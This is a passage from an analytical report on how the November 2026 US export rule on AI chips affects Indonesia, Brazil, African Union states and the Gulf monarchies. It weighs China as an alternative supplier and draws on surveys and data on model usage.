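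Hafid also urged data-centre operators to find out who rents their computing power and for what purpose. This addresses the rental business more directly than Malaysia's proposed law, which would record chips and operators. But Hafid announced no penalty for operators who don't ask.

By then Nvidia had reportedly stopped its manufacturing partners, including Dell and Supermicro, from shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which was a more immediate problem for Indonesian buyers than licences. Hafid's ministry said the companies had not officially notified it. The reported halt is stricter than the US rule, which allows exports with a licence, and nobody has said how long the halt will last. Brazil is not among the countries affected.

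On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said Washington looked forward to working with Indonesia on secure AI exports, but that only trusted partners would keep their access. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reports no specific offer.

Indonesia has responded to the rule by asking for access to American chips. Airlangga's invitation to Huawei is the best evidence of a turn toward China, but he issued it four months before the rule, so the rule can't have caused it.

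### Brazil's AI plan and its supercomputer

In July 2024 Brazil's government presented the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024–2028, with a budget of about R$23 billion. About R$13.8 billion, or 60%, is for AI in business. Infrastructure and research get R$5.8 billion, public services R$1.8 billion and training R$1.2 billion, with the rest going to short-term projects and regulation. More than half of the budget was to be credit, so reaching that total depends partly on how much companies borrow. It is unclear how much of the money Brazil has spent.

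A public supercomputer is the part of the plan most exposed to US export controls. The science ministry intends to spend about R$1 billion on computing capacity through the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), and the machine may need thousands of AI accelerators, according to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026). The supercomputer is meant to make Brazil less dependent on foreign computing infrastructure.

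Buying from a European manufacturer would not solve the problem. The French company Eviden supplied the latest expansion of Santos Dumont, the laboratory's existing supercomputer, but the accelerators came from two American companies, Nvidia and AMD.

### Redata: tax relief with an uncertain legal basis

In September 2025, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created Redata, a tax scheme for private data centres. It let companies buy servers and other equipment without paying several federal taxes, including import duty if no Brazilian equivalent existed. In return, they had to use clean energy, set aside 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market and invest 2% of the value of their purchases in Brazilian research and development.

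Lula used a provisional measure, which lapsed in February 2026 because Congress had not turned it into law. The Chamber of Deputies passed a replacement bill that month, but it is unclear whether the Senate has approved it. Queiroz still described Redata in November as a stimulus to private investment.

Redata makes foreign chips cheaper, but it can't ensure that operators are allowed to import them. The 10% condition also let operators sell up to 90% of their capacity abroad. BIS has now restricted sales of this kind to Chinese customers.

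### TikTok at Pecém

The largest Chinese-linked project is far bigger than the national plan. In December 2025 TikTok announced that it would invest more than R$200 billion in a data centre at Pecém, a port and industrial complex in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Its partners are Omnia, a data-centre company owned by the Brazilian investment firm Pátria, and the wind-power developer Casa dos Ventos. They planned to open the site in 2027.

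The Brazilian and Chinese governments cooperate on a more modest scale. Brazil is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Yuniar. In 2024, it agreed with China to set up a joint laboratory on mechanisation and AI for family farms.

Brazil's cloud market still depends heavily on American companies. In September 2024 Microsoft promised R$14.7 billion over three years and Amazon R$10.1 billion through 2034. Chinese providers are gaining ground, with government contracts and prices 40% lower, according to a November 2026 headline on the business site C-Level Folha.

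US law makes it harder to supply Pecém with advanced chips. Exporters already needed a licence to supply ByteDance because it is Chinese. If Omnia owned the chips and rented them to TikTok, the new limits on remote access could apply. Their exemption for recommendation systems might cover TikTok's ranking of videos, though not the training of a chatbot. But the exemption covers only remote access, so Omnia would still need a licence to bring the chips into Brazil.

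Some commentators think Pecém is the reason Brazil is on the US list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) calls it the most likely explanation, but this is an inference, because BIS has not explained why it chose Brazil. Queiroz points out that the agency named no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of diversion there.

The inference is reasonable. Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list, as Lucas noted in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* (2026), so Washington presumably saw something unusual about it. The Nvidia scandal gave the rule momentum, according to C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026), but it centred on a Singapore company and doesn't explain Brazil's inclusion. But the data centre at Pecém is due to open in 2027, so it is unlikely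 to have diverted any chips by November 2026. Pecém therefore makes more sense as a reason for precaution than as evidence of wrongdoing.

### A trade dispute that now includes chips

Another possible explanation is Brazil's poor relationship with Washington. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. His administration also opened a trade investigation into Brazil's rules on digital trade and electronic payments. The investigation was based on a different law from the tariffs the Supreme Court struck down.

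In *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*, Galão (2026) treats the chip restrictions and US pressure on Brazilian farm exports as parts of one growing conflict. When BIS released the rule, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies was about to vote on a bill about large technology companies. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so Washington could delay them to extract concessions on such laws, though there is no public evidence that it has.

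Brazilian companies' immediate concern is competition from American-owned rivals, which are exempt from the new licence. ABES, the Brazilian software industry association, warned on 17 November that the rule could raise costs and put local companies at a disadvantage. Lucas adds that universities and research centres may also face extra procedures.

The rule makes no exception for public buyers, so the LNCC supercomputer may also need a licence, depending on which chips the laboratory chooses. Brazil could fund the purchase and complete the tender but still be unable to take delivery.

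The Lula government's first response was to assess the impact of the US chip restriction, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). ABES wanted government and industry to approach the US authorities together. A 2025 law allows Brazil to retaliate against unilateral trade measures, but retaliating would do little to get the chips delivered.

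### How much could China replace?

The answer depends more on the layer of the AI stack than on the country.

| Layer | Indonesia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and data centres | Much of the investment, though Gulf investors are an alternative | Some of the investment; local wind power reduces the need |
| Chips | A small project at most | A small project at most |
| Cloud | Most ordinary services, but little advanced AI computing | Many ordinary services, but little advanced AI computing |
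| Models | Nearly all uses | Nearly all uses |
| Applications | Many; ByteDance is already a major online retailer | Many, though customers would have to leave American software |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace, but using Chinese ones for a single public project might be feasible. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. A supercomputer with 2,000 of them would have used 1% of that maximum. Beijing might well spare that many for a diplomatic success, but probably not enough for a whole country's commercial data centres. Brazil would also have to accept the software work and legal risk that come with Ascend chips. If it bought them after BIS had refused the LNCC a licence, that would be a clear case of US export controls pushing a country toward China.

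Switching to a Chinese cloud company would help Indonesia and Brazil more with ordinary hosting than with training AI. Alibaba or Huawei can host an Indonesian shop's website or a Brazilian ministry's files without advanced AI chips, but either company would itself need a US licence to offer Nvidia chips for training a large model. Indonesia has more Chinese cloud capacity to fall back on than Brazil, but this doesn't give it much more AI computing power.

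Models are much easier to replace than chips. Indosat and GoTo could adapt a Chinese open-weight model to Indonesian, as they did with Llama and Gemma. Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that built its early models by training Llama further on Portuguese text, could also switch to a Chinese model. The companies would have to repeat some training and testing, which would still require chips.

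## The African Union, the Gulf states, and what surveys and usage data show

Indonesia and Brazil could pay for many of the chips they want if Washington granted the licences. Most African governments could not, and they have little computing power to lose. The African Union (AU), with 55 member states, is therefore mostly concerned with who will hold Africa's data and write the global rules. The Gulf monarchies, by contrast, were rich enough to bargain for chips directly, and they gave up some Chinese ties to get them.

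### What the African Union asks for

The African Union's main AI policy document is the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024. According to the strategy, Africa had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023 and could meet about 10% of its own demand for them. Most African countries' universities and research institutes lack advanced graphics processors, and a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans. The strategy calls for shared regional data, investment in computing and common African positions before major international negotiations.

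It also acknowledges that data sovereignty rules, along with poor connections, make it difficult for African researchers to use computers abroad. A country that keeps its data at home before it has enough computers may slow down its own researchers.

In April 2025, 52 African countries and the African Union signed the Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in Kigali. They promised "sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region of the continent, an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, and a $60 billion fund. A year later, the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) called for African control of the whole AI ecosystem, through policies such as local data storage, technology transfer and source code disclosure. At a UN conference in Morocco that month, African ministers and technology leaders discussed keeping data on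 the continent, according to allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026).

These documents state no preference for American or Chinese suppliers. Any company willing to build data centres in Africa could satisfy the demand for local storage. American companies that keep their models closed would find it harder to disclose source code than Chinese companies that already publish their weights, although weights are not source code.

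### What the Union cannot make its members do

The African Union leaves its members the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying out its AI strategy. Only six members had a stand-alone AI strategy when the Union adopted its own. The core projects start in 2028, after a review in 2027. The Kigali declaration sets no deadline for the fund and no penalty for a government that buys from elsewhere. In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council was still asking the Union's Commission to speed up work on an African AI fund and a common position on AI, peace and development.

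Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, warn that the African Union's bodies could end up with conflicting AI policies. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, focuses more on how the Union can influence global rules while others control the infrastructure. She points out that it can coordinate African positions before negotiations reach their final stages.

So far, African governments have chosen their AI partners separately. Ten African countries were among the 29 that signed up to the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). One was Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, had become the African Union's AI champion that February. Ethiopia's government described its membership as a commitment to international cooperation, and Xinhua's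 *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) mentions no promise to buy Chinese technology.

### An American-linked and a Chinese-linked project

In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced an "AI factory" in South Africa with Nvidia chips. It planned to start with about 3,000 chips and later expand to 12,000 across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, at a cost of up to $720 million. Google and the US government's development finance agency had already invested in Cassava.

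Senegal opened a national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, in June 2021. A Chinese loan covered the cost of about €70 million, and Huawei supplied the equipment. Then-President Macky Sall ordered the government to move its data there from foreign servers, citing digital sovereignty.

Both projects keep African data in Africa. Senegal's was built to store government files and run public services, so it doesn't need advanced AI chips. Cassava uses such chips to rent out computing power for AI. A government could reasonably want both kinds of project, since they serve different purposes. Cassava depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips, while Senegal has a Chinese loan to repay and Huawei equipment to maintain.

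Some African leaders are also looking beyond the US and China. AI was a central topic at the Africa Forward Summit, which Kenya and France hosted in Nairobi in May 2026, as Ndege reported in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (2026).

### What the Gulf states gave up and what they received

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country giving up Chinese ties for American chips. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for the Gulf. That December the head of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, said it would phase out Chinese hardware. Early in 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments, including a stake in ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, reportedly took over the fund that had held the Chinese stakes, so the emirate may have given up less than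 G42 did.

The larger deal came with President Trump's visit in May 2025. The two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Emirates had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

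Actual licences have been much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 would draw roughly 50 megawatts before cooling, or 1% of the planned campus's power capacity. Microsoft received licences in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 older A100 chips to its own data centres in the Emirates.

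Saudi Arabia gave up less. Humain said it would not buy Huawei equipment, but it was founded only in May 2025 and had no Huawei systems to remove. Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and the state oil company, Aramco, said in 2025 that it was running DeepSeek's model in its data centre. Humain hopes to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, so the November 2025 approval covered about 6% of its plan.

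It is unclear how many of these chips have arrived. The Gulf states still need licences under the November 2026 rule. Their bargain improves their chances of approval, but Washington can delay or refuse it.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats the Emirates as a model of deliberate alignment by a country with a strong bargaining position. It gave up some independence in exchange for access to American models and a place in the American data-centre network. Chatham House calls such alignment a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. That seems right for chips. But the G42 concessions date from the Biden administration, so they are evidence that export controls can extract commitments, not that the later policy of AI dominance did so.

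### Why poorer states can't copy the bargain

The Emirates could offer money, cheap energy and a state-linked company able to drop its Chinese suppliers quickly. Few African governments have any of these. Even if the Kigali declaration's fund reached its full $60 billion, it would equal about 4% of the Emirates' investment pledge, or roughly $40 per African. Nearly half of Africans have no electricity, as Dersso and Habu point out, so a five-gigawatt campus would be hard to power and hard to justify politically.

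A poorer country might still offer to exclude Huawei, but if Huawei already runs its telephone networks, replacing the equipment would cost money and the government might lose Chinese loans. Washington also gains less from a small market than from a trillion-dollar investor.

Chatham House says hedging also requires staff who can combine American, Chinese and domestic systems and write contracts that prevent any supplier from locking the government in. It thinks hedging works best for countries such as Singapore and Japan. A country without that expertise may end up with several suppliers, none of which it could easily replace.

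Pooling demand would help, and the Kigali declaration's regional data centres are a step toward this. Liu (2026), of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, similarly argues that middle powers should build partnerships around complementary strengths because they cannot achieve independence in AI. The African Union could negotiate on behalf of a large market, but only if its members agreed to buy together.

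### Opinion in Southeast Asia

The best-known regional survey comes from Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute. Each year it asks academics, officials, business people and others who follow regional affairs whether the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) should align with China or the United States if forced to choose. In early 2024, 50.5% of 1,994 respondents chose China. In the next survey, run from 3 January to 15 February 2025, 52.3% of 2,023 respondents chose the United States.

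| Respondents choosing China | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN average | 50.5% | 47.7% |
| Malaysia | 75.1% | 70.8% |
| Indonesia | 73.2% | 72.2% |

The averages give each country equal weight, so they don't represent the region's population. The respondents are also an informed elite, and the question isn't about AI. Both surveys predate the tariffs of April 2025 and the November 2026 rule, so they can't show whether the tariffs or the rule changed opinions.

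The survey results are more useful as a baseline. Malaysian and Indonesian respondents strongly preferred China long before Washington put their countries on the chip list, so a similar result now would not be evidence that the rule had pushed them toward China. Their governments have nonetheless spent the weeks since the rule asking Washington for access, so elite opinion evidently doesn't decide where a country gets its chips.

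### Who uses Chinese models

**Individuals.** American services still lead in most countries, but DeepSeek made large gains in early 2025. *The Other AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), reports that DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in 140 markets, including Brazil, in the weeks after its release. Downloads may reflect only curiosity, but a RAND study of website traffic in 135 countries found that Chinese models' share of visits rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025.

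In January 2026, Microsoft published estimates of DeepSeek's share by country, based on Microsoft's own usage data for the second half of 2025. The estimated share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek use across Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. The exact figures deserve some caution because Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and sees its traffic only indirectly. They also leave out people who use a DeepSeek model through another company's app.

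DeepSeek's popularity in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, is decent evidence that cutting off American products can push users to Chinese ones. But ChatGPT is available in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, where DeepSeek's popularity is probably due more to its app being free.

Figures by country are much scarcer for companies. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed 100 trillion tokens, the units of text that models process. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly use over the year to late 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so a bank in Jakarta or São Paulo may behave quite differently.

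American companies have a stronger position in cloud computing. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 59% of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity.

States and state-backed institutions make a more deliberate choice when they pick a base model to adapt to their own languages. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI began with American models. Nigeria's N-ATLaS, which the communications ministry and the company Awarri released in September 2025, also adapts an American model, Meta's Llama 3, for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English.

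AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, first built the fourth version of its regional model, SEA-LION, on Google's Gemma 3. In November 2025 it added a variant based on Alibaba's Qwen3. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 and a state university built their reasoning model, K2 Think, on the older Qwen2.5, then replaced Qwen2.5 with the university's own base model in January 2026. In Uganda, the non-profit Sunbird AI chose Qwen3 as the base for Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages.

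These examples aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that model choice isn't a reliable sign of geopolitical loyalty. Singapore belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, and G42 had replaced its Chinese hardware with American chips, yet both used Qwen. Language coverage is a simpler explanation. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Alibaba claims Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects, while Llama 4 covers 12, though they add that Alibaba's figure may partly reflect marketing.

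### Is China the safer supplier?

People who think US policy pushes countries toward China can cite a June 2026 order in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to restrict its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to US nationals. The department later lifted the order, but Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, see it as proof that Washington can cut off leading models whenever it wants. A hospital that had built its records system on Fable could have lost access to the model overnight, a risk it would not face with a downloaded copy of Qwen.

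American diplomacy may add to the pressure. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) described Washington and large US companies as trying to force a binary choice on other countries. Wong and colleagues report that by September 2026 US officials had drafted a letter warning Pax Silica members that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Some in China see an opening. Wang reports in the South China Morning Post that a Chinese academic has advised Beijing to use Trump's second term to make its products indispensable to middle powers.

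The argument is much weaker for chips, which are scarce in China too. Beijing is also not obviously a safer supplier. It announced sweeping export controls on rare earths in October 2025 and suspended them a month later. Tariffs can push countries toward Washington as well as away from it, since those that depend on American customers have more reason to appease it.

Distrust of the United States also does not necessarily benefit China. Chatham House finds that worries about American control of data are pushing middle powers toward sovereign cloud services, domestic computing and open-source models. Only the shift to open-source models clearly helps Chinese companies. Wong and colleagues want ASEAN to use both countries' technology and build more of its own.

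### The pull of American chips and capital

Lu and Winter-Levy make the best case that Washington can win countries over. In July 2025 they argued that only the United States could export advanced chips in large quantities, and that a country's first cloud supplier would be hard to replace. They wanted Washington to offer data centres and financing in return for narrow commitments, such as aligning on export controls and removing Chinese equipment from sensitive networks. G42's concessions fit this argument, and Malaysia's cooperation with US enforcement partly supports it.

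Demand for American chips remains strong. Wong and colleagues describe a planned campus on the Indonesian island of Batam with 170,000 Nvidia accelerators, nearly five times as many as G42 was approved for in November 2025. But its operator, Firmus, is Australian, so the project doesn't qualify for the exemption for American companies. This gives the developers a strong reason to accept American conditions, but also a reason to question their choice of country.

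The Carnegie argument is hard to use in defense of current policy. Lu and Winter-Levy proposed courting Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and warned that Washington would have to tolerate some Chinese technology in such countries. The November 2026 rule made chips harder to obtain in two of the five. The Carnegie argument also depends on a Chinese chip shortage that may not last. If Huawei can export on a large scale in a few years, countries that complied only because they had no alternative will have one.

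### Price, availability and local politics

In *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a brief for the Hudson Institute in Washington, John Lee gives less weight to American pressure. He argues that the region's developing countries fear missing out on AI and will take a "good enough" Chinese product that is cheap and available now rather than pay more or wait for a better American one. Chinese companies also work through local partners, bundle models with data centres, training and loans, and sell surveillance systems to governments that want them.

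Chinese cloud companies typically charge 20 to 40% less than American ones in Southeast Asia, according to Lu and Winter-Levy. Countries in the region also make different choices despite facing the same US policies. Lee notes that Singapore can choose its partners and mostly works with Western companies, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have few options and tend to adopt Chinese systems.

Google sponsored the research for Lee's brief and would benefit from the greater American presence he recommends. That doesn't invalidate his evidence, but his investment data end in 2021, before the current boom. He also probably overstates how hard it is to switch away from open models. Singapore added Qwen to a project built on Gemma, which suggests that a capable team can change base models fairly easily. A ministry whose data centre, loans and technicians all come from China would find it much harder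 to switch suppliers.

Price doesn't explain everything either. DeepSeek's app is free in both Brazil and Belarus, yet its share is highest where American companies don't offer their services. And a discount on Chinese cloud services, however large, would not have gotten G42 the chips it wanted.
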